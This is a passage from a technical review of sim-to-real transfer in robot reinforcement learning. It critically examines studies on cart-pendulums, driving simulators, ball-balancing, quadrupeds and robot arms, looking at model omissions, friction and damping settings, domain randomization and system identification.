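To find out which omission caused the failures, Xu and Tran used sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a system's behaviour changes when a parameter changes slightly. For a state variable z and a parameter p with nominal value p\*, the sensitivity is

s = (∂z/∂p)·p\*.

Raising p by 1% changes z by about s/100. The multiplication by p\* makes it possible to compare parameters that have different units. Xu and Tran ran both policies on the detailed model, combined the sensitivities into one score per parameter, and ranked 12 parameters from most to least influential. These are six of them:

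| Parameter | Rank with the linear-trained policy | Rank with the detailed-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 | 2 |
| Back-EMF constant | 2 | 5 |
| Cart damping | 5 | 9 |
| Pendulum length | 6 | 1 |
| Motor inertia | 10 or 11 | 10 |
| Hinge damping | 12 | 11 |

Of the three parameters that the linear model omits, only the cart's damping ranks clearly higher with the linear-trained policy. Xu and Tran therefore suggest that damping may be one of the main reasons for the failures. The detailed model's damping value came from experiments on the equipment, so the true value may differ.

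The equations give some further support. The back-EMF constant and the cart's damping affect the motion only through their sum, the total drag on the cart. Both parameters rank higher with the linear-trained policy, as expected if that policy were unusually sensitive to drag.

The analysis also leaves room for doubt because each rank compares parameters under only one policy. A parameter ranked fifth under one policy could have a smaller effect than a parameter ranked ninth under the other. The linear model also omits the pendulum's inertia as a rod, but the analysis doesn't rank that inertia, so it can't show whether the omission mattered.

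The linear-trained policy kept the pendulum upright on the detailed model, which includes all of the estimated damping. Leaving damping out of training was therefore not enough to make the pendulum fall in simulation, so something else about the real equipment must have contributed to the fall on the bench. Bates lists several effects that simulations of such pendulums usually omit, including dry friction on the cart, play in the motor and wear on the gears. Xu and Tran did not test the role of damping directly, either by restoring it to the linear model, retraining and returning to the bench, or by deliberately setting the friction to other values.

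### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a policy succeeds. Xu and Tran estimated it by running 40-second simulations from many starting states. A run counted as a success if the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright throughout the final second and the cart never went more than 0.2 metres from the centre.

| | On the linear model | On the detailed model |
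|---|---|---|
| Linear-trained policy | 26,583 starts (33%) | 16,318 starts (20%) |
| Detailed-trained policy | no result | 46,178 starts (57%) |

The percentages are shares of 80,979 sampled starts. The top row shows that one policy succeeds from fewer starts when the model changes. On the detailed model, the policy trained on that model succeeded from 2.8 times as many starts as the policy trained on the linear model.

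But the percentages are success rates for an unusual selection of starts. The researchers first sampled 5,000 starts from a box with speeds of up to 10 metres per second. At that top speed, a cart in the centre would pass the limit within about 0.03 seconds. They then sampled more and more widely around the starts that had worked, so a policy with more early successes may have received more of the later samples.

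The meaning of the total is also unclear. Xu and Tran describe the 80,979 as starts that met the criteria for success, but the three counts add up to 89,079, the same number with two digits swapped. If the total is the sum of all the successes, the percentages only show how the successes were divided among the three pairings. The policy trained on the detailed model still did better on that model, but the size of its advantage depends on the sampling.

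### Swinging the pendulum up

The detailed model was accurate enough for balancing, but not for swinging the pendulum up from below. Xu and Tran (2026) used a different algorithm to train a swing-up policy on this model with fixed parameters. The policy worked in simulation, but on the bench it drove the voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within two seconds.

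They then added a low-pass filter, which smooths the commands by moving the voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the policy's output at each step. This limits the voltage change to at most about 0.7 volts in 0.01 seconds. With this filter, they compared policies trained with different amounts of randomization. For some policies, the range of parameters widened gradually over the first 100 or 500 episodes. The simulated tests in the table added noise to the measurements and commands.

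| Randomized in training | Successes in 100 simulated runs with severe noise | On the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two policies) | 83 and 82 | failed |
| All parameters by 10%, widening gradually | 88 | failed |
| All parameters by 10% from the start | 0 | failed |
| Three motor parameters by 5%, widening gradually | 100 | worked |
| Those three and hinge damping by 10%, widening gradually | 88 | failed |
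| Those three and hinge damping by 10% from the start | 0 | failed |

(The first zero may be a misprint, because the published results also give an average time for reaching upright in those runs.)

The three parameters were the motor's inertia, its torque constant and its back-EMF constant. Xu and Tran chose them because they had low to moderate effects on a pendulum falling freely with no controller, so varying them would keep the model close to the equipment. Together, the variations changed the motor's strength by up to 5% and the total drag by up to about 6%.

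Surprisingly, such small changes could turn failure into success. The successful setting had no matching run without randomization, because its training script didn't allow the settings to be changed. The two policies trained with fixed parameters are nearly equivalent to that missing run, since the choice of parameters to randomize doesn't matter when none of them vary, and both failed on the bench. But only one policy was trained with the successful setting, so it may still have succeeded because of a lucky training run. Even that policy typically needed 15 to 40 seconds to get the real pendulum steadily upright, while in simulation it came near upright in about two.

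The returns were a poor predictor of which policy would work. In simulation without noise, the policy with the best return averaged −915 but never brought the pendulum near upright, while the policy that worked on the bench averaged −1,371. A policy loses about 10 points per step while the pendulum hangs straight down, or 7,000 over a full test, so the failed policy's episodes probably ended early, when the cart ran off the track. The penalty for leaving the track is 100 points, which is less than a policy loses during a full swing-up.

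*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar failure at another laboratory, where a swing-up policy trained on a nominal model did not work on a physical cart-pole. After one 10-second episode of training on the real cart-pole, the policy managed to swing the pendulum up and balance it, and after a second episode it did so consistently.

Adding detail to the simulator can also have drawbacks. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that highly realistic simulation can make policies harder to train, because real-world constraints limit what they explore. It also warns that parameter values measured for one simulator may not suit another. The pendulum experiments don't test the first claim, since training succeeded on both models.

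### Driving on asphalt and on ice

In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) compared models by the driving policies trained in them. Their detailed driving simulator, BeamNG, was too slow for training, so they recorded eight hours of a human driving in it and trained faster models to imitate its car. They then trained policies in the faster models and tested those policies in BeamNG, which stood in for a real car.

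Three of the models learned from asphalt data only. The kinematic model assumes the tyres never slip. The physics-constrained model has equations for tyre forces, and a network estimates their parameters within plausible limits. The third is a Transformer, a general-purpose neural network with no built-in physics.

| Training model | Prediction error after 1 second | Position error when driving in BeamNG | Average steering change per step |
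|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | 0.54 m | 0.99 m | 0.018 |
| Physics-constrained | 0.33 m | 0.89 m | 0.007 |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 0.95 m | 0.034 |

The Transformer predicted the car's motion best, but the physics-constrained model produced the policy with the smallest position error and the smoothest steering. Gu and colleagues then put seven patches of ice on the track and measured how far each car got before it spun out. They also used two other models in these tests: a physics-constrained model with a learned correction for the surface, and a version of the Transformer that takes the surface as an input.

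| Training model | Surfaces in policy training | Share of the icy track completed |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-constrained | asphalt | 29.6% |
| Physics-constrained with correction | asphalt | 40.4% |
| Physics-constrained with correction | asphalt and ice | 83.4% |
| Transformer with surface input | asphalt | 19.0% |
| Transformer with surface input | asphalt and ice | 58.7% |

The model that gave the best policy on asphalt therefore didn't give the most robust one. Most of the improvement came from including ice in training. The correction alone added 11 points, a small gain compared with the variation between the ten test runs. Among the three policies trained only on asphalt, the one from the plain physics-constrained model came second on ice, so good driving on asphalt didn't in itself make a policy fragile there. Gu and colleagues don't report how the ice-trained policies drove on asphalt,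 so there is no evidence that robustness reduced accuracy on that surface.

### Exploitation of model errors

A policy can fail because its response suits the wrong parameters, like the gain in the scalar system, or because the robot reaches states that never occurred in training. It can also fail because it exploits errors in the model. Training favours any behaviour that earns a high return in the simulator, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong.

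A policy can score higher in simulation than on the real robot even if the simulator is right on average. In a made-up example, a robot can use any of 1,000 gaits, each of which would earn 100 points on the real machine. The simulator's score for each gait has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Training picks the gait with the highest simulated score, which will be about 132 on average, but that gait still earns 100 on the real robot. If gaits with large errors also tend to be risky, the chosen gait will earn less on the real robot than an ordinary one.

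The broken wheel is probably an example. The detailed model had no wheels that could slip or break, so reversing the motor almost instantly carried little penalty in simulation. Xu and Tran note that rapid switching may be closer to the mathematical optimum. The filter made such switching impossible in training as well as on the bench, so the policy could no longer benefit from it.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a flexible model such as the Transformer may contain small errors that a driving policy can exploit. This is one possible explanation for the rough steering in BeamNG, but the Transformer's policy also had the highest rates of colliding and leaving the road in its own training environment, so some of its faults were present before the transfer.

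Another result fits the idea better. When Gu and colleagues gave the policy a label for the surface it was on, the distance covered with the corrected physics model fell from 83.4% to 28.8%. They suggest that the policy had learned to rely on the model's inaccurate version of ice. Without the label, it had to respond to the car's measured sideways speed and rotation.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Singh trained simulators made entirely of neural networks on 200 seconds of recorded walking by a simulated quadruped. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a separate physics simulator. The recording contains no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. The failed policies also took the learned simulator 6.6 to 7.9 times further from its training data than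 a policy known to walk did. This differs from the hopper, where the concern was that the policy, rather than the simulator, was outside its training data.

Better predictions didn't prevent this kind of failure. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a working learned simulator on new physics data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Singh worked alone with a physics model he had built, and none of the policies ran on a real robot. All the copies came from one original, so other learned simulators may behave differently.

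*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes training the simulator to guard against this kind of failure. One part of the method searches for the policy whose real and simulated returns differ most, and another adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. An error in the model doesn't always lead to a policy that fails, although the paper describes exploitation of even tiny errors as inevitable. The pendulum policy trained on the detailed model, which had no dry friction, still balanced the real pendulum.

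It is unclear whether exploitation also caused the linear-trained policy's failures on the bench. Its constant shaking might have been harmless in a model where the cart moves more easily, or the policy might have had the wrong gain for the real motor. Feeding short stretches of the recorded measurements and voltages into the linear model could help separate these explanations by showing whether the model predicts that the shaking steadies the pendulum. If the model predicts this but the real pendulum didn't steady, the policy was relying on an error in the model.

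## Setting friction and damping above or below the measured value

Xu and Tran's linear model left out the cart's damping, which amounts to setting its nominal value to zero. They did this to simplify the model, but an engineer can also deliberately set a nominal value above or below the best estimate. Training on such a value may work better if the policy tolerates errors in one direction better than in the other. In the scalar system, whether it was safer to overestimate or underestimate the motor depended on the penalty on actions. Friction and damping are harder to judge because they can both help and hinder a controller.

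### How friction helps and hinders

Dry friction resists motion with a force that hardly depends on speed, and it holds a stationary object still until the push exceeds a threshold. Viscous damping is zero at rest. Both take energy out of a moving machine, which makes it easier to stop, but dry friction also blocks small commands. *Benchmarking Sim-2-Real Algorithms on Real-World Platforms* (Menzenbach, 2019) lists the thresholds for a commercial ball balancer, in which motors tilt a plate. One motor needs 0.28 volts to start turning in one direction and 0.10 volts in the other. A policy trained without these thresholds might command 0.2 volts for a small correction, and the plate would respond in only one direction.

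Treede, in *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, studied a similar task. A simulated robot arm holds a plate and tilts it to bring a ball to the centre and keep it there. The ball starts to roll when the tangent of the plate's angle exceeds the rolling friction coefficient μ. On a level plate, a solid ball then slows down at a rate of (5/7)·g·μ. These two formulas give:

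| Rolling friction μ | Tilt needed to start the ball | Distance rolled on a level plate from 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | never stops |
| 0.05 (nominal) | 2.9° | 36 cm |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 9 cm |

A policy trained at zero friction can correct small errors with tilts too small to move the nominal ball. A policy trained at a friction of 0.2 learns to tilt the plate steeply and can rely on friction to stop the ball. The same tilts make a more slippery ball move too fast. The ball's mass appears in neither formula, and Treede found that changing it made no difference to the nominal-trained policy.

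### Training at low, nominal and high friction

Treede chose the nominal values arbitrarily because the real ball and plate were not available to measure. The policy observes the plate's angles, the ball's position, and their speeds, and commands the plate's angular acceleration. Treede trained it with TRPO, then trained further policies at the lowest and highest test values of each parameter. He tested every policy from 30 starting positions.

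The three training values for rolling friction were 0, 0.05 and 0.2, and each policy did best near the value it was trained on. When the real coefficient was higher than in training, the ball stopped short of the centre. When it was lower, the ball was still moving at the end of the test. The nominal policy got worse much faster above 0.05 than below it, although it also failed near zero. The policy trained at 0.2 worked over the widest range, but it only brought the ball to within about 15 cm of the centre.

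This is the most direct evidence for setting friction too high, although doing so reduces accuracy. The comparison is also biased towards high values because the range is measured in absolute terms. A 20% error is 0.04 at a coefficient of 0.2 but 0.01 at the nominal 0.05.

Sliding friction, which Treede varied separately, mattered only when it was lower than rolling friction, because the ball then slid before it rolled. The policies trained at the nominal and highest values performed about equally well, and both failed on balls with very little sliding friction.

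### A cautious policy and an aggressive one

Treede also trained policies with EPOpt, which varied the ball's properties, and RARL, whose adversary pushed the ball. The results for rolling friction were:

| Training | Less friction than nominal | More friction than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | ball keeps moving near zero friction | ball stops short |
| EPOpt | ball comes to rest near the centre | ball stops about 5 cm further out than with the nominal policy |
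| RARL | ball does not get close to the centre | ball gets within 10 cm, less than half the nominal policy's error |

Treede describes the EPOpt policy as cautious and the RARL policy as aggressive. The results are for individual policies, not averages over training runs.

EPOpt's caution probably comes from the balls it trained on rather than from its emphasis on bad episodes. The version that learned from all episodes did better than the one that learned from the worst tenth. Treede drew the rolling friction coefficient from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and set negative values to zero. About a quarter of the training balls therefore had no rolling friction, and the policy had to tilt gently enough for them. (The thesis labels 0.07 a variance, in which case the share would be over 40%.)

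Treede suggests that RARL copes with high friction because the adversary's push resists the ball in a similar way. But the adversary in the best RARL run could push with at most 0.01 newtons. For a 0.3 kg ball, that force is equivalent to raising the rolling friction coefficient from 0.05 to about 0.053, far less than the 0.2 that the policy tolerated. The push may have made the policy more aggressive in general, or the training run may have found an aggressive policy by chance. Adversaries limited to 0.001 or 0.1 newtons produced policies that left even the nominal ball moving.

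For a real robot, Treede recommends the EPOpt policy because it is the most cautious, and advises setting the friction values above their measured mean to improve its performance at high friction. This advice is an inference, because Treede did not train an EPOpt policy with a higher mean. Doing so might weaken the policy's performance on slippery balls. Moving the mean from 0.05 to 0.1 at the same width would cut the share of frictionless training balls from 24% to 8%. The abstract states that all the learned policies transferred to the real world, but Treede gives no results from real trials, so no reported hardware test supports the advice either.

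### A lopsided region on a rotary pendulum

Menzenbach tested policies on grids of two parameters at a time, which show where around the nominal point the policies succeed. One of the two machines was a rotary pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and the policy has to swing up and balance a pendulum attached to the arm's tip. Menzenbach trained a PPO policy on the nominal model and tested it in simulation at 36 combinations of gravity and motor resistance. An average return of about 450 counts as success.

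The failures look scattered until one multiplies the two parameters together. A motor with higher resistance produces less torque per volt, and higher gravity makes the pendulum harder to lift. The product therefore measures how weak the motor is for its load. Grouping the published returns by this product gives:

| Gravity × resistance, relative to nominal | Combinations tested | Average returns |
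|---|---|---|
| 58–91% | 21 | 4 to 94 |
| 96–106% | 9 | 539 to 552 |
| 114% | 3 | 34, 38 and 348 |
| 122% | 2 | 487 and 496 |
| 131% | 1 | 288 |

The policy failed every test in which the motor was at least 10% stronger for its load than in the nominal model. With a weaker motor the results were mixed, and the policy still succeeded at 122%. An engineer who expected this pattern should overestimate the motor's strength, so that the real motor is weaker than the modeled one. Erring in the same direction was safer in the scalar system when actions carried no penalty, and the voltage penalty here was small. But Menzenbach hand-picked one policy for the grids, and another PPO policy might succeed over a region of a different shape.

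These grids do not vary friction or damping directly, but they do vary resistance, which affects drag. In the pendulum's equations, the motor's own drag on the arm is inversely proportional to resistance and, at the nominal values, about 40 times the arm's modelled damping. The policy succeeded in one test where this drag was 27% above nominal and higher gravity kept the balance between motor and load almost unchanged. It therefore tolerated a moderate error in drag when the motor's strength relative to the load was nearly correct.

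On the ball balancer, the nominal-trained policy succeeded at every tested combination of gravity and ball radius, including balls five times the nominal radius, with an average return between 3,817 and 4,106. Its return fell sharply when Menzenbach varied all the parameters at once by larger amounts. Treede had found that the ball's radius hardly matters, so a grid that varied friction might have given quite different results.

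Menzenbach also ran the pendulum policies on the real machine. The policy trained on the nominal model never succeeded, while one trained with nine parameters varied by up to 20% succeeded every time. Those nine included both damping parameters, but also the masses, lengths and motor constants, so the trials can't show which variation helped. The model also omits dry friction, so part of the mismatch may have come from the model's structure rather than its parameter values.

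### Damping far above the training range

A policy can also tolerate a very large error in damping. *Hardware Conditioned Policies for Multi-Robot Transfer Learning* (Chen, Murali and Gupta, 2018) trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to put a peg in a hole by commanding the torque at each joint. One test drew the joint damping from 0.01 to 2 during training, then ran the frozen policy on 100 new arms in each of several damping ranges.

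| Joint damping in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01–2 (training range) | 100% |
| 2–30 | 100% |
| 30–40 | 85% |
| 40–50 | 47% |

The policy observed only joint angles and speeds, so it had no direct information about the damping. It probably succeeded because a heavily damped arm still moves in the direction of the push, just more slowly. The policy keeps pushing until the peg is in the hole.

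Chen, Murali and Gupta attribute the failures to the joints' torque limits. At a steady speed, the torque needed to overcome damping is the damping multiplied by the speed. A joint with a limit of 20 N·m, for example, could turn at up to 10 radians per second with a damping of 2, but at only 0.4 radians per second with a damping of 50. They suggest that some joints could not move at all. However, viscous damping alone can't hold a joint still, so some arms may have run out of time. Each attempt lasted at most four seconds, and successful insertions took longer as damping rose.

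This evidence comes from training on a range of models rather than a single nominal one. Training also varied the joints' dry friction from 0 to 10 and the link masses from a quarter to four times their defaults, which may have taught the policy to push hard. The researchers did not run the reverse test of whether a policy trained on heavily damped arms can control lightly damped ones.

### Making the physics easier to learn

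Friction affects training as well as the finished policy. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a 32 kg six-legged robot whose waterproof seals gave its joints unusually high dry friction. In the lower-leg motors it was about 1% of the maximum torque, compared with 0.13% in a common four-legged robot. They varied other parameters, such as joint inertia and motor strength, in training and tried several treatments of friction:

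| Dry friction in training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | the real robot walked backwards but fell when walking forwards |
| The measured value | the simulated robot stayed still throughout training |
| None at first, then added in small steps | the real robot shook badly and could hardly stand |
| Random, from 0 to 1.2 times the measured value | the real robot walked steadily and climbed stairs |

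Hu and colleagues suggest that friction blocked the small random movements a policy uses to explore early in training. The successful range included nearly frictionless joints, on which the robot could learn to walk. If the simulator sampled this range uniformly, the average friction was 40% below the measured value, a shift in the opposite direction from the one Treede advises. But Hu and colleagues did not train at a fixed 60% of the measured value, so the benefit may have come from the variation rather than the lower average. Their policy also inferred the joint properties from recent movements, so it could adapt to the real friction, which Treede's policies could not do.

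In its humanoid case study, *Too Much of a Good Thing* trains walking in two stages. The first stage uses a model that deliberately omits joint friction, delay and torque limits, and trains a policy together with a network that predicts the robot's next posture. The second stage trains a new policy in the best available model, a simulator validated against the real robot, and rewards it for matching the predicted postures. This second policy was then run on the robot. The paper doesn't compare this method with training directly in the validated simulator, so the benefit of the easier first stage is unmeasured.

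*AdaptSim* (2023) chooses simulator parameters by how well the resulting policy performs the task, even if other values match the target's motion more closely. In its pendulum task, standard system identification found parameters closer to the true ones than AdaptSim's, but the policies trained on them earned less reward. In a robot bottle-pushing task, system identification underestimated the friction, so the resulting policy pushed too weakly and did worse than one trained with AdaptSim's parameters. These results support choosing parameters by task performance, but they don't show that friction should always be set above the measured value.

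### Which direction is safer

Treede's single-value policies and the bottle-pushing task weakly support setting the nominal dry friction somewhat above the best estimate if the main danger is that the machine fails to start or stops short. If overshooting is more dangerous, as for a slippery ball near the edge of a plate, physical reasoning supports a lower value. A lower value may also be necessary for training to succeed at all, as with the six-legged robot.

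Underestimating viscous damping seems safer when the motors have torque to spare, but the evidence comes from one simulated arm trained on a range of values. Xu and Tran's failures on the bench are a reason for caution, because they may have come from leaving out damping. Overestimating motor strength is better in both the pendulum grid and the scalar system, but only when large commands carry little penalty.

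## A walking quadruped trained without randomization

If a policy tolerates much larger errors than the nominal model is likely to contain, an engineer need not worry about setting a value slightly too high or too low. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained such policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot. The policies learned on one nominal model and then walked on the real robot without further training. Peng and co-authors had earlier tried similar gaits on the same robot with policies trained on randomized dynamics, but those policies still needed adaptation on the robot before they worked.

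### From target angles to torques

The Laikago policy doesn't command torques. It adjusts a target angle for each of the 12 joints, starting from a rough reference motion in which the feet lift in turn while the body moves at constant speed. A simple controller at each joint then applies the torque

τ = k_p·(target angle − actual angle) − k_d·(joint speed).

Xie and colleagues set the gains k_p to 40 N·m per radian and k_d to 0.5. The policy observes the body's height, orientation and velocity, the joint angles and speeds, and the commanded gait and speed, but not the robot's mass or the delay in its commands. The reward is highest when the robot stays close to the reference motion. Training used PPO on 1,600 simulated robots at once and took six to eight hours on one graphics card.

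In training, the policy updated its targets about 40 times a second. On the real robot, Xie and colleagues raised this to 250 times a second and smoothed the targets slightly, because large jumps in torque could harm the motors. The higher rate also let the real robot correct its movements faster than the simulated one had.

### Tolerances in simulation and on the robot

To measure tolerance, Xie and colleagues increased one disturbance at a time and recorded the largest at which the robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds. They tested three policies per gait in simulation, but only one per gait on hardware to limit the risk of damage. Diagonally opposite legs swing together in a trot, and legs on the same side swing together in a pace.

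| Limit of tolerance | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 ± 3 kg | 10 kg | 20 ± 3 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms |
| Lowest joint gain, in N·m/rad | 27 ± 2 | 27 | 23 ± 1 | 30 |
| Uphill slope | 11 ± 1° | 4° | 13 ± 1° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The model's likely errors are well within these limits. The manufacturer's body mass figure is typically accurate to within 5%, and the robot's own delay is usually under 4 ms. Lowering the joint gain mimics motor friction, and the real robot could lose a quarter of its nominal gain when pacing and a third when trotting.

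However, the simulated tests overestimated several of the real tolerances by a factor of two or three. Xie and colleagues conclude that simulation and reality agree better for trotting. This is true for added mass, joint gain and downhill slopes, but the real robot climbed slopes of only 4 degrees with either gait. For pacing, the large difference between simulated and real tolerance to added mass may come partly from how the researchers added the mass. In simulation they made the body heavier, while on the real robot they put a box of bricks on top, which raises the centre of mass. A higher centre of mass could matter more in a pace, when the legs on only one side support the body.

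The criterion is also lenient, because a robot that stays upright passes even if it ignores the commanded speed. These limits therefore don't measure regret. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the simulated hopper, whose policies fell after small changes when trained at a single mass. The hopper has one leg, its policy commands torques directly, and it has no reference motion to follow. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

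### Soft joints and body velocity

Peng and co-authors had used a stiff joint gain of 220 and not given the policy the body's velocity. Xie and colleagues tested each choice separately. They trained pacing policies without body velocity and trotting policies with a gain of 160. A gain of 220 could make their robot unstable. They trained three policies for each setting, with and without randomization. Randomized training varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, joint gain by 20 N·m per radian and delay from 0 to 20 ms.

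| Policy | Added mass | Delay | Sideways push | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 ± 3 kg | 17 ± 1 ms | 43 ± 2 N | walked |
| Pace, no body velocity | 18 ± 0 kg | 12 ± 2 ms | 22 ± 0 N | failed |
| Pace, no body velocity, randomized | 9 ± 4 kg | 38 ± 2 ms | 13 ± 5 N | failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 ± 3 kg | 17 ± 1 ms | 50 ± 7 N | walked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 ± 12 kg | 17 ± 4 ms | 18 ± 6 N | failed |
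| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 8 ± 1 kg | 41 ± 1 ms | 12 ± 8 N | failed |

The tolerances in the table come from simulation. A parameter sweep over mass and delay would not have identified the policies that failed. The stiff trotting policies tolerated as much delay as the soft ones and, on average, twice the added mass, although they varied widely. In all four failing designs, the tolerance of sideways pushes was at most about half that of the original design. Randomization lowered push tolerance further on average, even though it greatly increased delay tolerance.

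Without body velocity in the policy's input, the pacing robot often fell sideways. A robot drifting to the left needs a different step from one drifting to the right, even in the same posture. The joint speeds give some information about the drift, but evidently not enough. Training with sideways pushes didn't help, because the policy still couldn't observe the motion it had to correct. Doyle's counterexample shows a similar weakness in linear controllers that can't measure the full state.

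The real Laikago has no direct sensor for body velocity, so a Kalman filter estimates it from the robot's acceleration, joint angles and foot contacts. The estimate could be biased, which made the robot drift when commanded to step in place. Xie and colleagues corrected for this by adding an offset to the estimate while the robot was operating, and they did not need to train the policy further.

The effect of the joint gain follows from the torque formula. Suppose a foot lands early and stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target. The controller applies 4 N·m if the joint is soft, with a gain of 40, and 16 N·m if it is stiff, with a gain of 160. Supporting the body with 12 N·m requires a target 0.3 radians beyond the joint's actual angle if the joint is soft, but only 0.075 radians if it is stiff. A policy with soft joints therefore mainly chooses forces, while one with stiff joints mainly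 chooses positions, which works well only if those positions match the actual ground. In recordings of a hip joint, the gap between target and actual angle was large at a gain of 40 and much smaller at 160. On the real robot, the stiff trotting policy sometimes kicked a foot backwards before it had landed.

### What randomization cost and what it gained

Xie and colleagues also randomized the dynamics for the original trotting design, and its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot. Wider training ranges had sometimes lowered returns on the 18 simulated tasks too.

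Randomizing only the delay, from 0 to 20 ms, raised the longest delay the policy tolerated from 17 to 32 ms, again both in simulation and on the robot. This was unnecessary for the Laikago, whose own delay was less than 4 ms, but Xie and colleagues mention another quadruped, the Ghost Minitaur, whose delay was long enough that earlier researchers had to randomize it. They recommend randomizing only parameters that are likely to be wrong in the model and that matter to the policy's performance, and using simulated tests to find them.

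Simulated tests can miss some of these parameters, as the uphill slopes show. Xie and colleagues did not test changes in ground friction, which they had not found to be a significant problem in practice.

### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings". One policy that works without randomization is enough to show that it isn't always necessary, and they have one for each gait. They ran only one of the three policies per gait on the robot, so they don't show how often such training succeeds.

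Conditions were also favourable, with accurate mass data, a short delay, slow gaits, and a joint gain that the researchers had tuned by experiment. They expect a larger gap between simulation and reality for running and jumping. Xu and Tran found that swing-up policies trained without randomization failed on the bench pendulum.

The claim that randomization is not sufficient has weaker support, because it rests on two altered designs, each tested with one gait and one set of ranges. The same variation of 20 N·m per radian was half of the soft gain but only an eighth of the stiff one. A wider range, or a policy with memory, might have worked. The earlier failure by Peng and co-authors adds some support, since they used a similar design and their own randomization.

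### Random forces on a robot arm

Both nominal training and randomized parameters did worse on a robot arm. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained policies for a seven-jointed arm to reach a point, push a puck to a goal, and tilt a plate to slide a puck to a goal. For the nominal model, they fitted the arm's controller gains, damping and joint friction to its recorded motion, but they had to guess the puck's friction.

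They compared this nominal model with three kinds of randomization. One drew 31 to 67 simulator parameters at random for each episode. Another kept the parameters fixed and applied random forces to the arm and the puck at every step. A third combined random forces with sensor noise and delay. The table gives success rates on the real arm for policies that see only the current observation:

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Puck fell off the plate |
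|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

The policy trained on the nominal model succeeded in every simulated test of all three tasks. On the real arm, it succeeded in about one in five attempts at reaching and pushing, and in the third task the puck fell off the plate every time.

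Valassakis and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best in the other rows, partly because random forces did not always earn the highest returns. They still judge random forces to be at least as effective as randomized parameters and much easier to set up. Random forces required 7 to 13 settings, which took a few hours to tune. The randomized parameters took several days to tune, and the researchers could adjust them up to twice after seeing how the policies performed on the real arm.

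The pushing results exaggerate the difference in transfer. The policy with randomized parameters succeeded in only 55% of its own simulated tests, while the one trained with random forces succeeded in all of them, so some of the gap on the real arm arose because the randomized task was harder to learn. Each reaching or pushing figure comes from 21 attempts and each sliding figure from only seven, so the single success at sliding is weak evidence.

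Valassakis and colleagues suggest that random forces help with wrong parameters by taking the simulated robot through a wider variety of states, including those it will meet in reality. This fits the idea that policies trained on a nominal model fail partly because they reach states they never met in training. The forces can't imitate a lasting change in mass, because a heavier hopper behaves like a nominal one under an extra downward force, and the forces here average zero.

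Policies with memory could in principle infer the dynamics from recent motion, but they mostly did worse on the real arm than policies without it. Valassakis and colleagues think the episodes may have been too short, or the networks not tuned enough. In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues later applied random forces to walking robots and report that these forces can emulate randomized dynamics there too.

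### Better nominal models or wider ranges

More recent hardware experiments compare widening the training range with improving the model at its centre. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, used a Unitree Go2 quadruped carrying a 4.7 kg payload, about a third of its own weight, and a Unitree G1 humanoid. They identified the parameters in four steps:

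1. Record the real robot's motion while it runs existing policies.
2. Replay the recorded commands in many simulators with different parameters.
3. Keep adjusting the parameters until the simulated motion matches the recording as closely as possible.
4. On the Go2, calculate which commands would reveal most about the parameters, record the robot's response to them, and repeat the fit.

They then trained policies on each model and ran them on the robots. Errors in the table are relative to that of a policy trained on the default model with a moderate range of randomization, which is set to 1. The Go2's default model already included the payload.

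| Task | Default model, wider range | Identified model, steps 1–3 | Identified model, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward 0.85 m | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn 135° | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow a commanded velocity | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilt the body to commanded angles | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Follow a commanded velocity (humanoid) | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

Widening the randomization range helped with only one of the five tasks and made the forward jump much worse, while identifying the model improved every task. But all of these policies trained on a range of models. Even those with an identified model trained with the body's mass varied by 20% in either direction, compared with 40% in the wider setting. The experiment therefore shows that moderate randomization around a better model beat wide randomization around a worse one, but it doesn't show that an identified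 model works without randomization.

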